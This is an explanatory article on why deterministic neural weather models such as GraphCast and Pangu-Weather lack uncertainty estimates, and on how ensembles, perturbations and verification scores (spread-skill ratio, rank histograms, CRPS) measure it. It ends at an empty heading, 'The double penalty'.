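# Forecast uncertainty in deterministic neural weather models: why it is missing and how well ensembles, perturbations and dropout restore it

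## What do neural weather models predict, and why is a single forecast not enough?

A neural weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and estimates its state some hours later. Weather services have traditionally relied on physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air and need a supercomputer. A neural model contains none of these equations and is instead fitted to decades of past weather, after which it takes very little computing to run. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that a 16-day forecast from the US weather service's neural model takes about 0.3% of the computing that the service's main physics-based model needs, although the physics-based model also uses a grid about twice as fine.

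Most of the best-known neural weather models are deterministic, meaning that they return the same forecast every time they start from the same state. Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* that this makes it impossible to quantify how uncertain the forecast is. Several groups have since built neural models designed to produce a range of forecasts. Weather services still run deterministic models too, and researchers have put a good deal of work into adding uncertainty estimates to them.

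### Training pairs and rollouts

Nearly all of these models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It combines a forecast model with all available observations to give a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals, including over places where nobody was measuring. ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6, but the first part will not appear until towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). For now, ERA5 remains the common reference for scoring as well as training.

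Developers cut the ERA5 record into pairs of states a fixed interval apart, often 6 to 24 hours, and train the network to turn the earlier state into the later one. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the task as

$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{NN}_{\theta}(\mathbf{x}(t))$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the global state of the atmosphere, $\Delta t$ the interval and $\theta$ the network's adjustable weights. Training changes $\theta$ until the output lies as close as possible, on average over some forty years of pairs, to the ERA5 state for the later time. In the case of GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, "close" means a small squared difference at every grid point, weighted by latitude and height, according to *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026).

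The state in Huawei's Pangu-Weather consists of five quantities (geopotential, humidity, temperature and two components of the wind) on 13 pressure levels, plus four more at the surface. That makes 69 global maps with a grid spacing of 0.25°, or roughly 70 million numbers. These numbers are all best guesses at the weather and include no estimate of error.

One pass through the network covers only a few hours. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each output back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. A ten-day rollout with a 6-hour model takes 40 passes, and any error in one pass carries into the next. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that moving from 6-hour to 24-hour steps in an experimental six-week model cuts the passes to a quarter and limits the accumulation of errors. Developers can also train the network on short rollouts. GraphCast's developers started with single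 steps and lengthened the training rollout to 12 steps, or three days.

A few models appear often in research on forecast uncertainty. FourCastNet (2022), from a team led by NVIDIA researchers, was among the first to forecast the whole globe at 0.25°. Pangu-Weather (2023) consists of four networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, which users can combine to reach a lead time in few passes. A 31-hour forecast, for example, takes one 24-hour, one 6-hour and one 1-hour step. GraphCast (2023) has about 37 million weights and takes the two most recent states, 6 hours apart, as input. FuXi (2023), from Fudan University, is a chain of three networks, which its developers tuned separately for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15 to slow the build-up of error, as *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes.

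ECMWF's own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), comes in two versions. AIFS Single gives one forecast and entered service at the end of February 2025. AIFS ENS gives 51 different forecasts. ECMWF launched it on 1 July 2025, arguing that the single forecast was accurate but that users would get much more value from the full range of possible scenarios (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both versions and stopped its experimental runs of FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Those three are now mostly research subjects, with one large exception in the United States.

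### Why weather needs probabilities

Every forecast starts from an initial condition, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. ECMWF makes this estimate by combining a short-range forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). Instruments have errors and coverage is uneven, so the estimate is always slightly wrong, and more so in some places than in others.

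Because the atmosphere is chaotic, errors in the estimated starting state grow during a forecast. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System, divides this growth into stages. At the start, the possible true states of the atmosphere form a compact cluster around the estimate. Early in the forecast the cluster stretches, much faster in some directions than in others. Later it bends into a complicated shape, and eventually it covers every state the climate allows, at which point the forecast has no predictive value left. Most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks. The model also adds errors of its own, because physics codes can't resolve every cloud and neural networks learn the atmosphere imperfectly.

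The spread of possible outcomes matters for decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a town can put up flood barriers for 1 unit of money, and a flood without them does 5 units of damage. The town should then put up the barriers whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%. Suppose also that the river floods when more than 100 mm of rain falls, and that the forecast is 68 mm.

A single forecast of 68 mm fits two very different days. On one, fifty equally plausible forecasts all lie between 58 and 78 mm, and the chance of a flood is close to nil. On the other, 38 of the fifty give 50 mm and 12 give 125 mm. Their average is also 68 mm, but the chance of a flood is 24%, and doing nothing costs the town 1.2 units on average, against 1 for the barriers. With only the single forecast, the town cannot tell these days apart. If it lowers its trigger to 60 mm, it will put up barriers on both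 days and waste them on the first. It could also look up how often past forecasts of 68 mm were followed by a flood, which would give it a probability, but one averaged over both kinds of day.

Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that are meant to cover what may happen. Each forecast is a member, and members differ because of small changes to the starting state or the model, called perturbations. The probability that the town gets more than 100 mm is the share of members above that amount. The simplest summary of an ensemble is its spread, the standard deviation of the members around their mean, which is ideally large when the forecast is uncertain. Scher and Messori (2020), in *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, also mention that the average of the members is, over many cases, a better forecast than a single run.

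In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, compared ECMWF's neural and physics-based ensembles on the storm and found that both indicated early that extreme rain was possible. Both forecast too little rain, and the neural ensemble underestimated it more, probably in part because its grid spacing is about 30 km, compared with about 9 km for the physics-based ensemble.

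### Two sources of uncertainty

A forecast from the equation above can be wrong for two reasons. The input $\mathbf{x}(t)$ may be wrong, which is initial-condition uncertainty, or the function $\mathcal{NN}_\theta$ may be wrong, which is model uncertainty. Each calls for a different kind of perturbation. Running the same model from many slightly different starting states represents initial-condition uncertainty, while representing model uncertainty requires varying the model. Bülte and colleagues describe the omission of model uncertainty as a natural shortcoming of ensembles built only from altered starting states.

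ECMWF designed its first physics-based ensembles on the view that errors in the starting state dominate. Evidence supported this view, since disagreements between two centres' forecasts usually came from differences in their starting states rather than in their models. ECMWF only later added random changes to the model to represent the second source, model error.

Initial-condition error and model error are hard to tell apart, even after the event. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate them in past GraphCast forecasts. They adjusted either the starting state or a small correction to the network's weights so that each forecast followed ERA5 as closely as possible. Both methods improved the forecasts by similar amounts, and mixtures of the two did about as well whatever the proportions, so the size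 of the improvement does not show where the error came from.

In earlier work, Vonich and Hakim cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average by adjusting only its starting states. When they gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day 4. Better estimates of the atmosphere should have helped both models, so much of the change was evidently compensating for faults particular to GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models, the gap between the models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. Both methods require knowing the outcome in advance, so they can be used for diagnosis but not for forecasting.

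Scher and Messori raised a related doubt in 2020. A neural network learns from data that contain errors, which affect its weights, so uncertainty in the starting state and uncertainty in the model may be less distinct than in a physics-based model. They judged ensembles only by their results, regardless of which part of the system was varied.

### How a physics-based centre builds its ensemble

ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction have both run ensembles as part of their daily forecasts since 1992. Neural ensembles are usually compared with ECMWF's current ensemble, IFS ENS, which has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control. Its forecasts run out to 15 days, and its members differ in both their starting states and their physics.

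To make the starting states, ECMWF first estimates the present weather 50 times, each time adding random noise to the observations in proportion to their estimated errors. It also varies the forecast model used in the estimation, along with sea-surface temperature, soil moisture and sea ice. The 50 estimates differ slightly, and the differences reflect where observations are good and where they are poor. On their own, these differences grow too little during the forecast, as ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* acknowledges. An ensemble with too little spread for its errors is under-dispersed, and so overconfident.

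To make up for this, ECMWF adds singular vectors, which are the changes to the starting state that grow fastest over the next 48 hours. It computes 50 of them for each hemisphere outside the tropics and up to 30 for the tropics, and gives each member its own random mixture. It does this partly because the model's state has on the order of a billion dimensions and the ensemble has 50 members, so purely random perturbations could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow. A small spread might then mean either a predictable day or a poor sample. The repeated estimations sample errors that have grown in the recent past, while the singular vectors sample structures likely to dominate the error from about day 2 onwards.

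To represent uncertainty in the model's physics, ECMWF varies the formulas that stand in for processes too small for the grid, such as convection, cloud and turbulence. From 1998 it did this by randomly altering the combined effect of those formulas. *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* (Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, 2024) credits that scheme with increasing both the spread and the skill of the ensemble over 25 years. The replacement scheme, in use since November 2024, varies 27 uncertain elements within the individual formulas. The random changes are correlated over distances of 1,000 and 3,000 km and over periods of 3 and 30 days, rather than drawn independently at each grid point. In its May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF changed this scheme to reduce the ensemble's spread in wind at 10 metres.

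### Neural ensembles now in service

AIFS ENS instead gets its variety from random noise inside its network, so ECMWF can produce as many members as it wants by changing the random seed. Even the control member, which starts from the unperturbed state, contains this noise. ECMWF trained the first version on a loss derived from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is computed over a whole set of forecasts, and the May 2026 version on a multi-scale loss. The system produces forecasts out to 15 days, four times a day.

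Lang and Magnusson reported that the first version beat IFS ENS by up to 25% on upper-air measures, though the physics-based ensemble remained better for wind at 10 metres. They also found too much spread for a range of upper-air variables and suspected that the starting states were the cause. These used the same perturbations as IFS ENS, including singular vectors, which suited a model with larger errors.

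The US agency NOAA based its neural weather models on GraphCast. AIGFS, which produces a single forecast, is GraphCast with further training on American data. AIGEFS is a 31-member ensemble, and Wang and colleagues describe how it covers both sources of uncertainty. Its members start from the perturbed states of GEFS, the agency's physics-based ensemble, and use sets of network weights saved at different points in training. Each member is deterministic, so all the spread comes from differences in starting states and weights. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) carried the agency's announcement of the launch on 18 December 2025.

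NOAA accounts differ slightly on how good AIGEFS is. Wang and colleagues called it comparable to GEFS in October 2025, while NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports an extra day of forecast skill. NOAA also combines the two ensembles into a third, HGEFS, which has 62 members and forecasts 10 days ahead instead of 16. Wang and colleagues found that HGEFS consistently beat both AIGEFS and GEFS across the major atmospheric fields, in both the error of the ensemble mean and the match between spread and error. However, its hurricane intensity forecasts were worse than those of GEFS alone.

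## How is an ensemble's stated uncertainty checked against its errors?

NOAA's developers compared HGEFS with its two component ensembles partly on how well the spread matched the error. This check takes many forecasts, because a single one provides almost no evidence.

Suppose four members forecast noon temperatures of 10, 12, 13 and 15 °C, and the real temperature is 17 °C. The ensemble mean is 12.5 °C, so its error is 4.5 °C, more than twice the spread of 2.08 °C. This one case doesn't show that the ensemble is overconfident, because the real temperature would regularly exceed every member of even a perfect ensemble. If the four members and the real temperature all come from the same distribution, each of the five values is equally likely to be the highest, so the real temperature exceeds every member one time in five.

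Ideally, an ensemble's forecast for each day would match the distribution of weather that could follow. In *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, Dirkson and Buehner (2025) point out that nobody can test this directly, since each day has only one outcome. Researchers therefore pool forecasts from a season or year and check whether the outcomes, taken together, behave like extra ensemble members.

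A year of global forecasts contains fewer independent cases than it seems to, because neighbouring places and successive days have similar weather. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) tested a neural ensemble on 337 forecasts from 2018. They reduced each forecast to one global score, then estimated the margin of error by resampling blocks of consecutive dates rather than single dates.

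### Why the spread should match the error

Take one place and one day. Let the $M$ members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and the true value $y$ be independent draws from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The ensemble mean $\bar{x}$ misses $\mu$ slightly because it averages only $M$ draws, and this miss has variance $\sigma^2/M$. The true value misses $\mu$ too, with variance $\sigma^2$. The two misses are independent, so their variances add:

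$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{x}-y)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \sigma^2 = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

The members give an estimate of $\sigma^2$:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(x_m-\bar{x})^2$$

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ makes up for measuring distances from the members' own mean, and with it $s^2$ equals $\sigma^2$ on average. Averaging over many days and then taking square roots gives

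$$\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}} \times \text{spread}$$

where RMSE is the root mean square error and the spread is the root of the average $s^2$. The uncertainty $\sigma$ may differ from day to day, because the first equation holds for each day separately.

The factor is 1.12 for 4 members, 1.05 for 9 and 1.01 for 50. Adding members brings it closer to 1 but never removes the error, because the truth is a single draw from the distribution and can fall away from the middle even when the ensemble estimates the middle well.

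Dirkson and Buehner derive the same result from a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that swapping the truth with any member leaves the joint statistics unchanged. It allows members and truth to rise and fall together over a year, as they do because all are warmer in summer.

### The spread-skill ratio

The spread-skill ratio is the ensemble's spread divided by the RMSE of the ensemble mean. A ratio below 1 usually means that the ensemble has too little spread, and a ratio above 1 that it has too much. The exact formula varies between papers.

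*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for global weather models, defines the ratio as the quotient without correction. A perfect ensemble then scores below 1, at 0.99 with 50 members and 0.89 with 4. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on an ensemble model from Google DeepMind, multiplies the quotient by the factor derived above. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) subtracts the sampling error of the ensemble mean, $s^2/M$, from the squared error. A perfect ensemble scores 1 with either correction, but the two give slightly different scores for imperfect ensembles.

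*Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, the average absolute difference between two members divided by the average absolute error of a member. This also equals 1 when the truth behaves like another member. For the four-member example, the formulas give quite different values:

| Version | Formula ($S$ = spread, $E$ = RMSE of the mean) | Value |
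|---|---|---|
| Rasp and colleagues | $S/E$ | 0.46 |
| *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* | $S/\sqrt{E^2 - S^2/M}$ | 0.48 |
| *GenCast* | $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}\; S/E$ | 0.52 |
| *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* | mean difference between members ÷ mean error of members | 0.59 |

With 50 members, the first three are nearly equal, so the choice matters mostly for small ensembles. For models that output quantiles instead of members, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) first estimates the mean and variance by integrating over the quantiles.

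A constant bias distorts every version of this check. An ensemble that always runs 1 °C too cold looks under-dispersed because the bias adds error unrelated to uncertainty. Developers can avoid this by subtracting the average error at each location before computing the ratio.

### Rank histograms and PIT histograms

A rank histogram shows where the truth falls among the members. For each forecast, the evaluator counts how many members lie below the true value. With $M$ members there are $M+1$ possible positions, each with its own bin. In the example, 17 °C lies above all four members, so the case goes into the last of five bins.

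If the truth behaves like another ensemble member, it falls in each bin of the rank histogram equally often, and the histogram is flat. Too little spread gives a U shape, because the truth falls outside the ensemble's range too often. Too much spread gives a dome, and a constant bias gives a slope. Even when the spread is right, the truth should fall outside the range 40% of the time with 4 members and about 4% of the time with 50.

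Some methods forecast a full probability distribution rather than a set of members. Evaluators check these forecasts with a probability integral transform (PIT) histogram. For each case, they look up the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the observed value. Over many cases, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a U shape again means under-dispersion.

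Rank histograms can reveal a fault that the ratio misses. In *WeatherBench Probability*, Garg, Rasp and Thuerey (2022) scored ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperature at 2 metres and found a ratio of 0.69 at day 3, which on its own suggests too little spread. But the rank histogram peaked on one side, where the truth fell below all the members, which pointed to a bias. The histogram for rain had a similar peak, which they thought might come from the model's well-known tendency to forecast drizzle too often.

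The shape of a rank histogram is not conclusive either. Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. In one of his examples, some forecasts run too high, some too low and some have too much spread, and the faults cancel when pooled. A U shape can come from forecasts that are too warm in some situations and too cold in others, even if their spread is right. One safeguard is to draw separate histograms for different kinds of weather.

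### The continuous ranked probability score

An ensemble can pass all of these tests without using any information about current weather. For example, Rasp and colleagues use the weather on the same date in each of the 30 years from 1990 to 2019 as a baseline ensemble. Apart from the effect of climate change, this year's weather is roughly another draw from that set, so the spread should match the error. A good forecast also has to be sharp, meaning its distribution is as narrow as calibration allows.

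The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines calibration and sharpness in one number, and lower is better. For a forecast with cumulative distribution $F$ and a true value $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\right)^2 dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value at or below $z$. The second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value, as the curve of a perfect, fully confident forecast would. The CRPS is the area under the squared gap between the two curves, and it has the same units as the weather variable.

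For an ensemble, $F$ is a staircase that rises by $1/M$ at each member, a construction that the documentation of the software library scoringrules sets out. In the example the staircase stands at 0.25 between 10 and 12 °C, 0.5 up to 13 °C, 0.75 up to 15 °C and 1 from there on. The perfect curve stays at 0 until 17 °C, so the score is

$$2 \times 0.25^2 + 1 \times 0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.75^2 + 2 \times 1^2 = 3.50$$

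An equivalent formula uses the members directly:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|x_m-y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}|x_m-x_n|$$

The first term is the members' average error, and the second reduces the score according to how much the members differ. Here the members' errors are 7, 5, 4 and 2 °C, which average 4.5 °C. The differences between the six pairs of members total 16 °C, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the second term is 32/32 = 1. The score is again 4.5 − 1 = 3.50.

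For a single forecast $x$, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, $|x-y|$. The integral gives the same result because the two curves differ by 1 between $x$ and $y$ and coincide everywhere else. Evaluators can therefore score deterministic forecasts and ensembles on the same scale. In this example, a single forecast of 12.5 °C would have scored 4.50, compared with 3.50 for the ensemble.

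Rasp and colleagues show why hedging or overconfidence cannot improve the score in the long run. If outcomes follow the distribution $G$, the average CRPS is the area under $(F-G)^2$ plus a constant that does not depend on $F$, so it is lowest when $F$ equals $G$. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum is $0.56\sigma$, while the best possible single forecast averages $0.80\sigma$, or 41% more. The same property makes a CRPS-based loss, like the one for AIFS ENS, suitable for training.

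The member formula gives small ensembles too little credit for spread because its double sum includes each member's difference from itself, which is always zero. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) derived the effect of ensemble size on the score and ways to correct for it. The corrected form, usually called the fair CRPS, divides the double sum by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$. In the example, this raises the credit to 32/24 = 1.33 and lowers the score to 3.17.

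Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, note that the uncorrected form favours models with low spread. The size of the effect is easy to work out for normally distributed outcomes and a correctly centred ensemble. The spread that gets the best average score is

$$\frac{k\sigma}{\sqrt{2-k^2}}, \quad k = \frac{M-1}{M}$$

With the uncorrected form, the best spread is 4% smaller than $\sigma$ with 50 members, 19% smaller with 9 and 62% smaller with 2. The corrected form makes the best spread $\sigma$ at any ensemble size.

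The correction treats the members as interchangeable random draws. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, defines a score as fair when it rewards members that behave as if they and the observation came from the same distribution. Some ensembles do not fit this description, including those with mirrored pairs of members, where one gets a perturbation and the other its exact opposite, and lagged ensembles, which combine forecasts started at different times.

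A good CRPS does not guarantee calibration, because accuracy can outweigh calibration in the score. One day ahead, Almeida and colleagues' ensemble had a spread-skill ratio of 1.03, while IFS ENS was clearly over-dispersed at 1.24. The neural ensemble's CRPS was still 71% worse than that of IFS ENS because its forecasts were much less accurate.

### How a ratio of 1 can mislead

Scher and Messori warn that the ratio of spread to RMSE is often computed wrongly, by averaging standard deviations instead of averaging variances and then taking the square root. Suppose a very large, perfect ensemble has a spread of 1 °C on half of all days and 3 °C on the other half. Its RMSE over all days and the square root of its mean variance are both √((1 + 9)/2), or 2.24 °C. The average of the two spreads is only 2 °C, which gives a ratio of 0.89 and makes the ensemble look overconfident. The mistake matters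 less when each root is taken over the whole globe. Rasp and colleagues found that taking the root before averaging over time, rather than after, changed RMSE by less than 2%.

Even a correctly computed global ratio can hide faults that cancel. If the spread is 1 and the error 2 over half the globe, and the reverse over the other half, the global ratio is 1 while the local ratios are 0.5 and 2. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* therefore reports a pooled global figure for its model, NeuralGCM, and also maps the ratio for each grid point and level. Almeida and colleagues calculated the ratio for individual weather stations and found that their ensemble was mildly under-dispersed nearly everywhere, especially over land, rather than badly so in a few regions.

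Dirkson and Buehner show that faults can cancel at a single location too. For members exchangeable with the truth, the squared spread (times $(M+1)/M$) minus the squared error of the mean is zero on average. For other ensembles they find that it averages

$$-(\Delta\mu)^2 + \Delta\sigma^2 - 2\Delta\Sigma$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the bias, and $\Delta\sigma^2$ is a member's variance over the whole period minus that of the real weather. $\Delta\Sigma$ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the real weather. In a reliable ensemble all three are zero, but the sum is also zero whenever there is no bias and $\Delta\sigma^2 = 2\Delta\Sigma$.

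They simulated 100,000 forecasts from such an ensemble, each with 50 members and a long-run variance four times too large. The spread matched the error and the rank histogram was flat, but when the ensemble forecast unusual weather, the truth typically lay among its least extreme members. A reliability diagram, which plots how often an event happened against the probability the ensemble gave it, showed that the ensemble forecast extremes far too often.

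The same pattern appeared in real forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner examined two summer months of five-day forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble, looking at temperature less than a kilometre up. Over the southeastern United States, after they removed the bias, the spread matched the error and the histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still overestimated the probability of unusually warm conditions.

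Developers often respond to a low spread-to-error ratio by increasing the spread, for instance by adding random noise to each member, but this can be the wrong correction. Dirkson and Buehner work through a case in which the members swing twice as far from the long-term average as the real weather does. In units of the real weather's standard deviation, their formulas give a spread of 0.63 and an error of 1.00, so the ensemble looks under-dispersed. Adding noise raises the spread to 1.00 and flattens the histogram, but the error stays at 1.00 and the members swing even further. The right remedy is to halve each member's departure from the long-term average, which reduces both spread and error to about 0.32.

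A change to the model can also improve the ratio while making the forecast worse. When Garg and colleagues switched off more than 10% of the units in three-day forecasts made with Monte Carlo dropout, the ratio rose slightly, but the error of the ensemble mean and the CRPS both got much worse. The ratio is therefore informative only alongside those two scores.

### Does a wider spread mean a larger error?

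An ensemble with the same spread every day could also have a ratio of 1, but it would not help the town with the flood barriers, which needs to know on which days the forecast is uncertain. Many studies therefore look at the correlation between spread and error over a set of forecasts.

The correlation between spread and error is hard to interpret because it is well below 1 even for a perfect ensemble. A spread of 2 °C means errors are typically about that size, but the error on a particular day may be close to zero or as much as 5 °C. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argued that the correlation should be higher where the spread varies more from day to day. They expected the spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes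 that a forecast of the error based on spread alone should be a probability distribution.

The ceiling is easy to calculate for normally distributed errors at one place. If $v$ is the standard deviation of the spread divided by its average, a perfect ensemble has a correlation between spread and absolute error of

$$\frac{c\,v}{\sqrt{v^2 + 1 - c^2}}, \quad c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

If the spread typically varies by 30% around its average, the correlation between spread and error is 0.36, and it cannot exceed 0.80 however much the spread varies. In *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014), Hopson recommends judging the correlation against its theoretical limit instead of against 1.

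Scher and Messori describe the measure as somewhat disputed, and their results support caution. Their neural ensembles had correlations of about 0.45 to 0.65, similar to those of a physics-based ensemble with much smaller errors. The starting perturbations that maximised the correlation were ten times as large as those that minimised the error of the ensemble mean, and they clearly worsened both that error and the CRPS.

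A more direct check is to group forecasts by their spread and compare the average squared error with the average variance in each group. When error is plotted against variance, the points should lie on a line with a slope of 1. Small ensembles make the slope look too flat, according to *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026). A variance estimated from a few members is noisy, so some of the highest values are high by chance, and the errors in those cases are not especially large. The paper tests this on ECMWF's sub-seasonal forecasts by treating each member in turn as the truth, which rules out model error as the cause, and the slope is still too flat.

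### What counts as the truth

ERA5, the usual reference, has errors of its own. Rasp and colleagues warn that its rainfall sometimes differs a lot from rain gauge measurements. Where pressure levels lie below the ground in high mountains, ERA5's values are extrapolations with no physical meaning, so the benchmark leaves those points out.

Errors in the reference add to the measured error if they are independent of the forecast. An ensemble whose spread and true error are both 1 °C, scored against measurements with an error of 0.5 °C, has an RMSE of 1.12 °C and a spread-to-error ratio of 0.89. The usual correction is to subtract the variance of the reference's error from the squared error. But a neural model trained on ERA5 and initialized from it may well reproduce some of ERA5's errors, so those errors are not independent of its forecasts. Scoring it against ERA5 can then hide them completely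 and make the ensemble's spread look sufficient or even too large.

Scoring against ERA5 also biases comparisons with IFS ENS. A neural forecast that starts from ERA5 has no initial error, while ECMWF's operational forecasts start from a different estimate and so have an initial error when scored against ERA5. Rasp and colleagues therefore score ECMWF's forecasts against its own operational analysis, and Garg and colleagues advise scoring each system against its own analysis. Brenowitz and colleagues scored all models against ERA5 but left out the first two days, after which the mismatch is about ten times smaller.

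ERA5's estimate for midnight UTC also uses observations from up to nine hours later, whereas the operational estimate has a look-ahead of only three hours. GraphCast's error differed by up to 5% depending on whether its forecasts started from ERA5 states with the longer look-ahead or from states with the shorter one.

Finally, the forecasts and the reference data have to be on the same grid. A model with a coarse grid cannot reproduce the detail in 0.25° data, so scoring it at that spacing penalises it for its grid. Rasp and colleagues convert all forecasts and the reference to 1.5° before scoring them. This changes the absolute scores considerably, though differences between models stay consistent. It also removes fine detail that a sharper model may get right.

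An ensemble's members should be converted to a coarser grid before their spread is computed. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) describes a 50-member ensemble scored at both 0.25° and 1.5°, with each member converted to 1.5° separately. Each 1.5° cell covers 36 of the 0.25° cells, and small-scale differences between members partly cancel when averaged. Computing the spread at 0.25° and then averaging the map would therefore overstate the spread at 1.5°. Winds in opposite directions also cancel when averaged, so the paper computes each member's wind speed on the 0.25° grid before converting it.

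## Why does training on average error leave the uncertainty out?

Each training pair contains only one of the outcomes that could have followed its starting state. The others appear only in pairs from other dates, when a similar state developed differently. The network has to fit all of these outcomes with a single output, and the output with the lowest average error is a kind of average over them.

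### The best single answer

Let $Y$ be the later value of some quantity at one place, such as the wind speed. Given the starting state $x$, it has a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For any forecast $a$, split the error into $(a-\mu)+(\mu-Y)$ and square it. The cross term averages zero because $Y$ averages $\mu$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-Y)^2 \mid x\right] = (a-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

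The forecast $a$ affects only $(a-\mu)^2$, which is zero when $a=\mu$, so the conditional mean $\mu$ minimises the squared error. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the error that remains, and the model does not output it.

The forecast that minimizes average absolute error is the median. Raising the forecast $a$ by a small amount increases the error by that amount for every outcome below $a$ and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above it. This lowers the average error as long as more than half the probability lies above $a$, so the average error is lowest where half lies on each side.

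Both losses are in common use. Brenowitz and colleagues list squared error for GraphCast and SFNO (a later network from NVIDIA) and absolute error for Pangu-Weather and FuXi. If the town with the flood barriers will get either 50 or 125 mm of rain, a model trained on squared error forecasts 68 mm, which is not one of the possible amounts. A model trained on absolute error forecasts 50 mm, with no indication that a flood is possible.

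Suppose a storm brings wind of 30 m/s if it crosses a town and 10 m/s if it misses, with equal chances. The best forecast under squared error is 20 m/s, which never happens. It is wrong by 10 m/s every time, so its RMSE is 10 m/s. Under absolute error, every value from 10 to 30 m/s does equally well. If the chance of a hit rises to 60%, the best forecast under absolute error is the median, 30 m/s, which leaves out the 40% chance of a miss.

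A network with some randomness inside could in principle give 30 on some runs and 10 on others, but training on squared error tends to remove this variation, because adding random noise of variance $\tau^2$ to a forecast raises its expected squared error by $\tau^2$. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) points out that such losses do not explicitly reward spread, whereas the CRPS does.

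These proofs apply to an ideal network with unlimited data. Real networks only approximate the conditional mean or median, and they also make other errors.

### Leith's factor

A realistic forecast would pick 10 or 30 m/s at random with equal probability. It would be right half the time and wrong by 20 m/s the other half, so its RMSE would be $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1 m/s. That is 41% higher than the 10 m/s RMSE of the 20 m/s forecast, although only the realistic forecast describes possible weather.

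The same ratio holds for any distribution. A random draw from the true distribution and the real outcome each vary around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Because they are independent, the squared error between them averages $2\sigma^2$. The conditional mean has an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, so the random draw's RMSE is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. C. E. Leith derived this in 1974 for a perfect model. Brenowitz and colleagues cite *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) as showing this factor in an ensemble of neural models.

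Leith's factor complicates comparisons between neural and physics-based models. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather. At long lead times, even a perfect model's run has an RMSE 1.41 times that of the average of all possible courses. A neural model can thus have an RMSE up to 29% lower just by returning something closer to that average. A model that represents the atmosphere more accurately would also have a lower RMSE, and RMSE alone doesn't show which of the two is the cause. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore go too far in attributing any claim of better deterministic skill at long lead times to reduced variance.

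### The double penalty

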